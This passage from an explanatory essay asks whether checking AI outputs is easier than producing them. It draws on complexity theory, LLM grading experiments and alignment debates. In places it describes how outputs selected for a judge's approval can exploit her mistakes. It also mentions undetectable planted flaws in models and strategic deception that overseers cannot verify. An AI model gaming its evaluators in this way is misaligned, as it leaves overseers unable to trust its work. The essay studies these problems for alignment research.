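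In another experiment, they compared ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers to these questions, and they used its results as the ground truth. They used Scott's π to measure how closely each grading method agreed with these results. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

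| Grading method | Agreement with the truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| A large model (DeepSeek-V3) judges the answer unaided | 0.72 |
| A small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) compares it with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares it with a reference answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of its errors, ordinary multiple choice gave the model credit for a question it could not answer without the options. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the correct 52%, but often gave credit for the wrong questions.

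The unaided judge has the same task as a supervisor of new work, and here it did much worse than a far smaller model with an answer key. On two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where people graded the answers, more than 80% of the strongest unaided judges' errors were failures of soundness, meaning that they accepted wrong answers. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But getting better at matching answers to a key would not help a supervisor of new work, who has no key.

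Answer matching can reject a correct answer that differs from the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore kept only questions that had a single correct answer and could be answered without seeing the options, which removed more than half of the questions. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

### When only one answer is correct

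Chandak and colleagues claim that for questions with exactly one correct answer, generation is computationally harder than verification if P ≠ NP. Part of their argument is sound and resembles Kosoy's: a judge with a generation oracle can check any answer by generating the correct one and comparing the two.

For the other direction, they argue that using a checker to generate the answer would mean trying strings one by one, possibly exponentially many. That is true of someone who can only submit candidates and see the verdicts, even if P = NP. But someone who knows the checker's rule may have a shortcut, just as we can solve x + 17 = 91 by subtracting 17 instead of trying numbers in turn. To show that generation is hard, one has to rule out every such shortcut for at least one problem with unique answers.

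In *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) asked whether NP-complete problems are hard because the number of solutions varies so much between inputs, and found that this is not the reason. Their method adds random conditions to a formula that may have many solutions. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, until only one is left.

The four solutions of F are (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). If the first condition is that exactly one of x₁ and x₃ equals 1, only (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) remain. If the second is that exactly one of x₁ and x₂ equals 1, only (0,1,1) remains. In general, nobody knows how many conditions to add, and the procedure may remove every solution or leave several. But *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions* (Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow) reports that a satisfiable formula with n variables ends up with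 exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(4n). For 300 variables, this is at least one in 1,200, so at least one of 90,000 attempts is practically certain to leave exactly one solution.

A fast algorithm for formulas with one solution would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all formulas. The randomised algorithm would run the first one on the result of each attempt and check any assignment it returned against the original formula. This would mean that NP = RP, where RP is the class of decision problems with a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that never outputs a wrong yes and outputs yes at least half the time when yes is correct. So unique solutions are hard to find if NP ≠ RP. Every problem in P is also in RP, so this assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

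Beigel and colleagues explain why replacing NP ≠ RP with P ≠ NP would be difficult. They constructed an imaginary setting in which every algorithm can consult the same extra source of answers. In this setting P ≠ NP, yet a fast algorithm can tell formulas with one solution from formulas with none. Most proof techniques in complexity theory would work equally well there, so those techniques can't show that P ≠ NP makes unique solutions hard to find.

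Every question in a benchmark is also supposed to have an answer. If every possible input has exactly one answer, the relevant assumption is P ≠ UP ∩ coUP, where UP contains the problems in NP with a checker that accepts at most one certificate for each input. Homan and Thakur prove that this assumption is equivalent to the existence of one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that only rearrange their inputs. The assumption holds if factoring is hard, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, apart from the order of the factors. It also implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP.

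The error makes little difference to what one should expect. The result about formulas with one solution is not known to follow from P ≠ NP alone, but it would follow if RP = P as well. Most complexity theorists think that RP = P, meaning that randomness adds nothing essential to polynomial-time algorithms.

Chandak and colleagues are more cautious about questions with many correct answers. They point out that generation tends to get easier as the share of correct outputs grows, while checking may or may not get harder. Checking an output by comparing it with another answer also stops working. If a judge writes her own sorting program and its code differs from the AI system's, she has learned nothing about whether either program works.

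## Treating worst-case hardness as typical

Even if a request to an AI system is an input to an NP-complete problem, P ≠ NP would not show that this particular request is hard. It would mean that every polynomial-time algorithm for the problem gets infinitely many inputs wrong, since a programmer could fix any finite number of errors with a table of correct answers. But the share of inputs that an algorithm gets wrong could still shrink towards zero as inputs get longer.

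People on both sides of the AI debate overlook this. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike appeals to P ≠ NP and then claims that most of the problems he has in mind, starting with SAT solving, "have been empirically shown" to be easier to evaluate than to solve, but experience with SAT solvers is more mixed.

The writer Ramez Naam argued that runaway AI improvement is unlikely because many real-world problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, are exponentially difficult, and making an AI system more intelligent may be too. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that answers him, objects that such hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case. It reports that people have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities and, for one with 1,904,711 cities, have found a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum.

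### Satisfiability in practice

The earlier estimate of 10⁷⁴ years for a formula with 300 variables assumed a machine that tries every assignment. Most modern SAT solvers instead use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which learns a new clause from each dead end. Suppose a solver starts on F by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The clause ¬x₁∨¬x₂∨x₃ then requires x₃ = 1, while ¬x₁∨¬x₂∨¬x₃ requires x₃ = 0. The solver merges the two clauses by resolution and adds the result, ¬x₁∨¬x₂, to the formula. It then undoes x₂ = 1 but keeps x₁ = 1. The new clause forces x₂ = 0, the clause ¬x₁∨x₂∨x₃ forces x₃ = 1, and the solver has found the solution (1,0,1). In F the learned clause excludes only two assignments, but in a formula with 300 variables it would exclude 2²⁹⁸, a quarter of all assignments.

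CDCL solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, 2026). Nobody fully understands why. The first attempts to explain which formulas are hard used random ones. Each clause in a random 3-SAT formula contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Any given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with 300 variables and 600 clauses has 2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰ satisfying assignments on average, or about 3 × 10⁵⁵. With 3,000 clauses, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, so practically every such formula is unsatisfiable.

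The switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, which is 1,281 clauses for 300 variables. Solvers take longest near this point. With far fewer clauses, many solutions exist, and with far more, the solver runs into contradictions early.

But Singh and colleagues note that the difficulty of industrial formulas has little to do with this ratio. They review several other explanations and find exceptions to each. For example, some formulas have a small set of variables that make the rest easy once their values are set, but solvers also handle industrial formulas that lack such a set, as they often do. Their own explanation is that a solver can refute some formulas piece by piece if a short summary of each stage is enough for the next. They prove that this works for formulas expressing that floating-point addition gives the same result in either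 order, but only for an idealised solver.

A formula's size alone is a poor guide to its difficulty. A formula with 930 variables can encode the statement that 31 pigeons fit into 30 holes without sharing. This is obviously impossible, but the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that relies on resolution can therefore fail on this formula and still solve one a thousand times larger.

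When a solver finds an assignment in seconds, checking it instead of searching saves the judge only seconds. When the solver reports that no assignment exists, checking that result may even take more computation than solving, as it did for the Pythagorean triples problem.

### Polynomial and affordable

Just as "NP-complete" does not mean that solving is unaffordable, "polynomial" does not mean that checking is affordable. Compare a checker that takes n³ steps with a solver that takes 2^(n/50):

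| Length n | n³ | 2^(n/50) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 4 |
| 500 | 125 million | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1.05 million |
| 1,500 | 3.4 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 1,600 | 4.1 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 2,000 | 8 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 5,000 | 125 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The exponential-time solver is faster than the checker at every input length from 2 to 1,596 and slower from 1,597 on. At a billion steps a second, an input of length 1,000 takes the checker one second and the solver a thousandth of a second. At length 5,000, the checker needs about two minutes and the solver needs 40 trillion years. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who joked that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is an exponential one "that I would rather run".

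AI outputs can be long enough to make even a cubic check impractical. For a document of a million characters, n³ steps at a billion a second take 32 years. Human checkers reach their limit much sooner. To make sure that no two of the 1,000 passages in a contract contradict each other, a reviewer has to compare 499,500 pairs. Complexity theory counts this as an easy check because the number of pairs is less than n², but at a minute per pair it would take her more than four years of full-time work.

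### Average-case hardness

Average-case hardness is a much stronger claim than worst-case hardness, and it is relative to a stated distribution, which assigns a probability to each input. Suppose the answer for a string of length n is "yes" if the first half is all zeros and the second half encodes a satisfiable 3-SAT formula. This problem is NP-complete, because any formula becomes an input once enough zeros are put in front of it. But if all strings of length 200 are equally likely, a program that always prints "no" is wrong less than once in 10³⁰ times. If the program instead prints "don't know" whenever the first half is all zeros, it is never wrong.

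If the strings instead come from someone who always starts with zeros, the second program never gives an answer. A claim about average-case hardness must therefore name a distribution. It also needs a careful definition of "efficient", as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in *Average-Case Complexity* (2008). Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, its average is about n² + 1 steps. On a machine that squares all running times, the average becomes exponential, because the one bad input now takes 2²ⁿ steps. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by allowing long running times if they are rare enough. The probability that the algorithm takes more than T steps must be at most p(n)/T^c, for some polynomial p and constant c > 0.

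Researchers mostly consider samplable distributions, from which an efficient randomised procedure can draw inputs. Without a restriction like this, the question of average-case hardness becomes trivial. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a single distribution under which every problem in NP is as hard on average as in the worst case.

If some problem in NP is hard on average, then P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that is fast and correct on every input is also fast and correct on average. Nobody has proved the converse. A natural way to prove it would be to show how to solve every formula using an algorithm that only does well on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan survey results that, under standard assumptions, rule out many proofs of this kind in which the questions put to the algorithm do not depend on its earlier answers.

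The problem was still open in October 2026, when *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied it for the whole polynomial hierarchy. The best result so far is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then randomised algorithms can solve each one on all inputs in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, a little less than exponential time.

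Goldberg and colleagues show that replacing this bound with a polynomial is equivalent to solving a problem about compression. Some strings, such as a million zeros, can be produced quickly by a program much shorter than the string itself. The problem is whether an efficient method for recognising such strings roughly would give an efficient method that is more precise. Goldberg and colleagues also show that most standard proof techniques cannot settle this problem.

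### Impagliazzo's five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds that nobody had ruled out. It illustrates them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem whose answer Grouse can then present to the class.

| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or randomised algorithms come close enough | Gauss solves every problem whose answer Grouse could present |
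| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Grouse can stump Gauss but doesn't know the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Grouse can stump Gauss and then present the answer |
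| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible, so strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favourite pupil can openly choose a problem that both of them can answer and Gauss cannot |

P ≠ NP rules out only part of Algorithmica, because fast randomised algorithms might exist for NP even if fast deterministic ones do not. It is compatible with the other four worlds, including Heuristica, where people would find almost all formulas easy to solve, whatever efficient method they used to generate them.

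Even there, hard problems might arise during research. Suppose, as Impagliazzo does, that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. All the time spent so far counts as time spent thinking up the next problem, so each problem takes three times as long to solve as the one before, and the eleventh would take 59,049 times as long as the first.

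Cryptography needs hard instances that someone can generate together with their solutions, such as the public number in an RSA key with its two prime factors. P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that this is possible. Hard instances might be too rare, as in Heuristica, or they might be easy to create but not with known solutions, which is how *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes Pessiland.

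A program that generates problems with solutions starts from random bits. If there are no one-way functions, someone who sees only the problem can usually find random bits that would have produced it, then run the program on them to get a solution. The earlier method of choosing an assignment first and writing a formula around it would therefore almost always give easy formulas in Pessiland. Likewise, Leike's encrypted dog stays secret only if one-way functions exist, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

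In 1995 Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, because RSA seemed secure, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Cryptographers have since built public-key systems on problems other than factoring, but nobody has proved any of them secure.

### A wrong hardness label

Chandak and colleagues distinguish matching an answer to a reference from checking it directly. Their example is a question that asks for a graph (a network of points joined by lines) with a cycle. They say that comparing the answer with a reference graph would be the graph isomorphism problem, "known to be NP-Hard". This problem asks whether relabelling the points of one graph can make it identical to another. It is in NP, with the relabelling as the certificate, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard.

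There is strong evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm that solves it in quasipolynomial time, which means at most 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. This bound can exceed every polynomial but is far below 2ⁿ. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, with every level above the second equal to the second. Few researchers expect either.

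A proof that comparing graphs is NP-hard would not show that ordinary graphs are hard to compare. Existing programs usually compare even large graphs quickly, although some specially constructed graphs slow them down.

The example has a simpler flaw, which is that a matcher requiring isomorphism would reject some correct answers. A triangle and a square both contain a cycle, but they are not isomorphic. Direct checking is better for such a question, as Chandak and colleagues suggest, but for a reason unrelated to computational hardness. Their experiments used exam-style questions from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and did not compare graphs, so they don't depend on the label.

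### Who chooses the input

A check can work well on ordinary inputs and fail completely on inputs that someone has chosen because they pass it. Below a million, the older primality test, which is based on powers of 2, accepts all 78,497 odd primes and 245 of the roughly 421,500 odd composite numbers. If a judge applies it to randomly chosen odd numbers from that range, 99.7% of those she accepts are prime. But a producer who wants to pass off a composite number as prime can offer 341 every time, and she will always accept it.

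The producer doesn't have to intend to deceive the judge. Suppose a faulty program randomly generates only composite numbers until one passes. It will need about 1,720 attempts on average, and every number that passes will be wrong. Training an AI system on a judge's approval, or having it write many answers and keeping the one she scores highest, can select for her mistakes in the same way.

Impagliazzo makes a similar point about designing small circuits in Heuristica. An engineer there could have an algorithm that correctly determines, for most circuits, whether they compute the required function. If she searched for the smallest circuit it accepts, she might find one of the rare circuits on which it fails. She would not care that it works on most circuits, since the one she wants to build is not typical.

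An adversary can exploit a program's running time as well as its errors. Quicksort, a common sorting method, repeatedly picks one item and divides the others into smaller and larger ones. A version that always picks the first item needs about 25 million comparisons on average for a shuffled list of a million items, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that attackers who can force such cases can overload a system.

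For satisfiability, there is a theorem about how easily someone can find an algorithm's mistakes. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, prove that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time algorithm that attempts to decide SAT, one can efficiently generate formulas on which it often errs. Their construction starts from the code of such an algorithm, B:

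1. Whenever B answers yes to a formula, use self-reduction to look for a satisfying assignment. If B answers yes to a formula but no to both versions of it with the next variable set to 0 and to 1, at least one of the three answers is wrong.
2. Write a formula φ expressing that there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which step 1 finds no assignment. If P ≠ NP, φ is true for infinitely many n, because otherwise step 1 would be a fast and correct way to decide SAT.
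3. For such an n, apply step 1 to φ. If B answers no, it is wrong about φ. If the search gets stuck, it has found three formulas that include an error. If it succeeds, the assignment describes a satisfiable formula on which step 1 fails, and applying step 1 to that formula must give one of the first two results.

This result is weaker than average-case hardness, which requires one distribution that defeats all efficient algorithms, because the formulas here depend on B. But a producer who knows how a judge works needs to defeat only that judge. The theorem does not apply directly to a human reader, who has no source code, and generating the formulas takes more computing time than running B. Gutfreund and colleagues also do not show that B can be tricked into accepting an unsatisfiable formula, since B may instead err by rejecting a satisfiable one. If the judge accepts a formula only when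 she gets a satisfying assignment, all her mistakes are wrong rejections.

Leike's warning about adversarial inputs is therefore an important exception to his principle. He mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain flaws planted in machine-learning models.

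### Outputs in a form that is easy to check

A judge can respond by restricting what the producer may submit. The judge who accepted only programs without loops or recursive calls could also allow loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every program she accepted would still halt, though perhaps only after a very long time. If she needs to decide for herself whether a formula is satisfiable, she can require at most two variables per clause, because a fast algorithm decides every such formula.

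The length of a proof can depend as much on its form as on the claim. Singh and colleagues show that some formulas about arithmetic circuits have a short refutation when divided one way, but that their method produces an exponentially long one when the division is poor. A judge could therefore ask the producer for the good division along with the claim.

The judge can also replace a check that usually works with one that works on every input. The Miller–Rabin primality test uses randomly chosen numbers instead of 2 and checks more of the remainders computed along the way. For every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal that it is composite. With 20 independent choices, the chance of accepting a composite number is below one in a trillion, however the producer picked it, as long as the judge makes her choices afterwards. She needs a worst-case guarantee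 here, and soundness in the definition of NP is also a worst-case guarantee.

These restrictions again make the judge lose some good outputs. They also guarantee only the property that the form makes easy to check, so a program whose loops all end may still delete the user's files. Leike accepts a similar loss for alignment research when he writes that people should discard a model's work if they cannot rigorously evaluate it. But a judge can be wrong about which of her evaluations are rigorous. If she had tried the older primality test on a thousand random odd numbers below a million, she would probably have seen no mistakes, yet she would still wrongly accept 341 as prime.

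## When "is this output good?" is not an NP question

A judge who accepts 341 as prime is wrong, because "prime" has an exact definition and 341 = 11 × 31. If she approves a business plan, there may be no definition of "good" that anyone could use to show she was wrong.

A question about acceptable outputs can be in NP only if "acceptable" has an exact definition. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for the request x. If a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a pair is in R, and every request that has an acceptable output has a short one, then "does x have an acceptable output?" is in NP, with y as the certificate. For "find a prime factor of x", a pair is in R if y is prime and divides x. Nobody has written down a rule for "recommend a refrigerator for me", so there is no defined problem for an algorithm to decide.

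### Four ways to lack a predicate

The refrigerator example comes from an online debate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. He believes that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways he had overlooked and would have paid to avoid. In the comments, one reader asked whether AI would be solving problems outside NP. Another answered that most real-world problems are outside NP and gave examples. The examples all lack a usable predicate, but for different reasons.

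In one example, the commenter pays a contractor for part of an app and receives a large amount of C code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that code meets a specification, but the commenter expects writing the specification to be at least as much work as writing the code, and often doesn't understand the goal well enough to write one. Suppose a dentist orders a booking system but has never thought about what should happen when a patient cancels an hour before an appointment. There is no rule yet to check the code against in that case. Another commenter described a customer who discusses an app with its programmer at length and establishes that it isn't what she wants, but may still not know what to ask for. A judge can therefore reject outputs without being able to state the predicate, though each rejection gives the producer little information.

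The commenter wants the refrigerator that is best by the buyer's own long-term values, so the standard is a person's considered judgement. Nobody can compute that judgement from a list of refrigerators and their features. The commenter doubts that even a perfect simulation of the buyer's brain would be enough, because people's long-term values are not the same as what they say they want or what they choose. A formal proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, because the buyer could check every step and still not know whether the premises described her values correctly.

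In other cases the standard is clear, but the answer depends on facts that are not in the input. The commenter imagines reading a paper claiming that FoxO, a family of proteins that regulate genes, mediates inflammation during an operation to reshape the skull. A reader can look for clumsy fabrication or suspicious statistics. But the same text could have come from a laboratory where the effect is real or from one that got a false result from unlucky samples. An algorithm that reads only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one, however long it runs. If 60 of 100 papers that look equally sound are correct, judging them by their text alone can't beat 60% accuracy, except by luck. Replicating the experiments can beat it because replication adds evidence that is not in the text.

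Missing facts can make a judgement impossible even in hindsight. Suppose 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The company launches it once, and it fails. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product has only a 37% chance of working, and its failure raises the chance that any given part was faulty from 1% to just 1.6%. A success would have shown that all 100 workers did their jobs properly, but the failure provides almost no information about any one of them. An AI system that contributes one part to a large project would be equally hard to assess.

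Finally, the answer may depend on consequences that nobody has seen yet. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of their problems took decades to appear. A programmer in the thread said he can review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could write it, but without knowing the plan for the whole project he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build. That becomes clearer after users have had it for a few months. It is even harder to judge whether the company is developing the right product.

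More computing power can help somewhat in predicting an output's consequences, as it does in weather forecasting, where people have measurements to start from and equations to solve. It can't replace measurements that nobody has made or determine which consequences would count as good.

### Two meanings of "problem"

The refrigerator comment concludes that choosing one is "decidedly not in NP", because its author couldn't write a Boolean circuit that is satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator is the best. Taken literally, this is wrong. For one buyer and one refrigerator, the answer is either yes or no, so either any satisfiable circuit or any unsatisfiable one would be correct. A single case is computationally trivial, like whether 91 is composite, and the buyer's difficulty is that she doesn't know which kind of circuit is correct.

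Another commenter explained the mistake better, pointing out that the discussion uses the word "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a formal question that someone can pose as a computational task. Choosing a refrigerator isn't known to be in NP because it is not such a task, regardless of how much computing it needs.

The commenter contrasted it with #SAT (pronounced "sharp SAT"), the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. For F the answer is four. #SAT is well defined, and a short program solves it by trying every assignment and counting those that work. But a count is hard to verify. Four satisfying assignments prove that F has at least four, but proving that it has no more requires showing that every other assignment fails. A count of zero means that a formula is unsatisfiable, so if every correct count had a short certificate, NP would equal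 coNP.

Computing power does help with #SAT. A computer that checks a billion assignments a second takes about one second on a formula with 30 variables, 18 minutes on one with 40 and 13 days on one with 50. A machine a thousand times faster could handle ten more variables in the same time. Better algorithms also help, and so does a powerful machine the judge doesn't trust, provided she can question it.

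One way to do this is the sum-check protocol. A machine that claims F has four solutions must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the numbers of solutions with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, here three and one. The judge picks a random number, and the machine must justify the polynomial's value there by repeating the step for x₂. They do the same for x₃, and the judge calculates the last value herself from the formula. If the claimed total is false, the machine's first polynomial has to be wrong. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so her random choices will almost certainly reveal the error. For 300 variables, she needs 300 rounds and a modest amount of arithmetic, although the machine may need an exponential amount.

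None of these methods helps the buyer choose a refrigerator, because they all start from the formula. As the second commenter observed, if she could write down a function that scored any refrigerator quickly and correctly, her problem would be in P as well as NP. She could score all 200 models on sale and pick the one with the highest score. P versus NP might become relevant if she wanted to design a refrigerator, since the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of choices, but she would still need the scoring function first.

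Another comment in the thread said that people have no idea how to verify a solution, rather than lacking the computing power to do it. Researchers who try to make AI alignment mathematically precise have the same gap to fill. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists the ingredients its approach requires. One is a function that scores model outputs, or perhaps states of the world, for goodness. ARC would accept a function that is slow and impractical to compute, as long as it is mathematically well defined.

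### Judging without a predicate

People constantly judge things without a formal predicate, and often judge them well. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* notes that buyers can compare smartphones by how nice they are to hold as well as by memory or number of pixels. Leike also argues that if companies couldn't tell which employees were doing good work, their promotions and dismissals would be essentially random, and companies that spent nothing on assessing staff should outcompete the rest. This suggests that assessment beats chance, but doesn't show by how much. A reader who defended Christiano in the 2024 thread said that even he considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at a job.

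Leike also describes a market where buyers fail to judge quality. Many nutritional supplements lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some are contaminated. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to detect these problems, so low-quality products flood the market. Phone buyers get better feedback. The owner of a phone with a poor battery notices within days and can warn others in a review, whereas someone who takes a useless supplement may feel fine and recommend it.

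Several readers thought Wentworth's examples of household objects missed the point. One said that Christiano's claim is that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator would matter to that claim only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that a buyer has far less time than a researcher who studies one product in depth. The buyer wants a product that improves her life, and it can do that even if more research would reveal ways to make it better.

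Wentworth replied that the properties people can easily verify usually leave out some that matter to them. He could easily have checked that his chair was comfortable for a minute, but he has often had a sore neck after sitting at a desk for a long time, and had to investigate to find that the position of the chair or screen was the cause. For AI, he argued, a single property that people can't verify is enough to block delegation if their survival depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether its concept of "human" or "dead" would extend to new situations as ours would.

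The critics are right about refrigerators and chairs, where a hidden flaw is a nuisance that the next purchase can correct, but Wentworth is right that this experience doesn't carry over to an AI system that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed the flaw. Neither point depends on complexity theory. A buyer without a predicate that defines a good phone relies on trying phones out, comparing notes and replacing the ones that disappoint her, so her success is evidence about tasks where she can do the same.

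### What 77% agreement shows

Leike's strongest numbers come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of the papers.

How impressive it is for two committees to agree on 77% of papers depends on how many they accept. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers at random, both accept a paper with probability a² and both reject it with probability (1 − a)², so they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the papers by chance. The table compares this with the actual 77%, assuming that both committees accept the same share.

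| Share accepted by each committee | Agreement expected by chance | Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 43% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 54% |
| 30% | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |

If each committee accepts 25% of papers, one that chose at random would accept 25% of the papers the other had accepted, while the actual figure would be 54%. So the reviews do contain information, as Leike says, but a different committee would have rejected almost half of the accepted papers. Chance alone would produce 77% agreement only if the committees accepted, or rejected, about 13% of papers.

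Leike adds that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or "spotlight". If this means that one committee accepted 94% of the papers that the other had rated so highly, it is strong evidence that reviewers recognise the best work. But if it counts every paper on which the committees agreed about whether it deserved a talk or spotlight, it may not be evidence of this at all. Two committees that each chose 3% of papers at random would also agree 94% of the time, because both would leave out nearly every paper.

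He calls the agreement much higher than the 70–80% among people who rated outputs for OpenAI, which is true of the 94% but not of the 77%. If those raters were choosing between two outputs, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is higher at a selective conference, where most papers are rejected, so the raters' agreement of about 75% would be further above chance than the conference's 77%.

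Agreement is also different from correctness. Suppose there is a fact about which papers deserve acceptance. When two committees disagree on a paper, exactly one is right, but when they agree, both may be right or both wrong. With 77% agreement, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. Two judges who both used the primality test based on powers of 2 would agree on every number, including 341, which the test wrongly passes as prime. Reviewers who share a liking for fashionable topics or long tables of results can agree for a similar reason.

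Leike leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance scientific knowledge and claims only that evaluation is easier than generation "for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". That task has a predicate, because a paper gets in if the committee accepts it. But this makes the committee's approval the standard, and someone who wants to know whether an AI system's research is true, or safe to build on, needs a standard other than reviewers' approval.

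### Wei's five conditions

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is more explicit than most about what must be in place before checking is easy. Its "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. A person or program can verify a solution within a few seconds.
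3. It is possible to verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check is as closely correlated with the quality of the solution as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 meets all five conditions. A program can check whether the small hexagons overlap and rank the arrangements by the side length of the large one. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests many candidate solutions, on problems of this kind.

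The first condition comes closest to requiring a predicate, but general agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a predicate. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a conjecture is true even though it is stated exactly, and everyone can agree on a standard that turns out to be wrong. #SAT with 300 variables meets the first condition but may fail the second. The refrigerator example fails the first condition because two sensible buyers may want different refrigerators.

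Wei's diet of bison and broccoli violates the second condition because the results take years. The fourth is also in doubt, because people who stick to such a diet may differ from others in ways that affect their health. Even with perfect data, the first condition would still be in question. If the diet lowered the risk of heart disease but made people miserable, we would have to decide what "beneficial" meant.

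Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. He also says that practically all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. This repeats the selection error, because success on popular benchmarks is good evidence about tasks for which someone has found a predicate, but researchers mostly leave other tasks out. Wei expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

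### Manufactured predicates

When a task has no predicate, developers can make one, for example by collecting people's ratings of outputs and training a model to predict them. The model can score any output, so "does this output score above 7?" is a precise question that can be answered quickly. Leike cites work on summaries as the first convincing demonstration that language models can learn fuzzy goals from human feedback. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, partly with about 50,000 comparisons. The training raised people's preference for the model's outputs as much as making it over 100 times larger would have.

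How well AI systems can learn people's standards depends partly on how complicated those standards are. One participant in the 2024 thread thought that human values are simpler than many people assume and that AI systems can learn most of them from data. Another doubted this because people are often unsure whether their own big decisions, such as moving to another country or changing jobs, were good. A model trained on ratings from people who are unsure learns to predict those ratings, which may differ from what the same people would conclude after more thought.

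A more transparent method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Someone shopping for a refrigerator might award three points if it fits a 60-centimetre gap, three if it uses less than 150 kilowatt-hours a year, two if it costs under £600 and two if it is quieter than 35 decibels. A person or a language model can then score every refrigerator on sale. The rubric makes judging faster and more consistent, and others can inspect the criteria and challenge them. The buyer also has to decide what she wants before a salesperson influences her. A rubric for an AI system's report might award points for citing a source for each figure, considering an objection and stating its degree of certainty.

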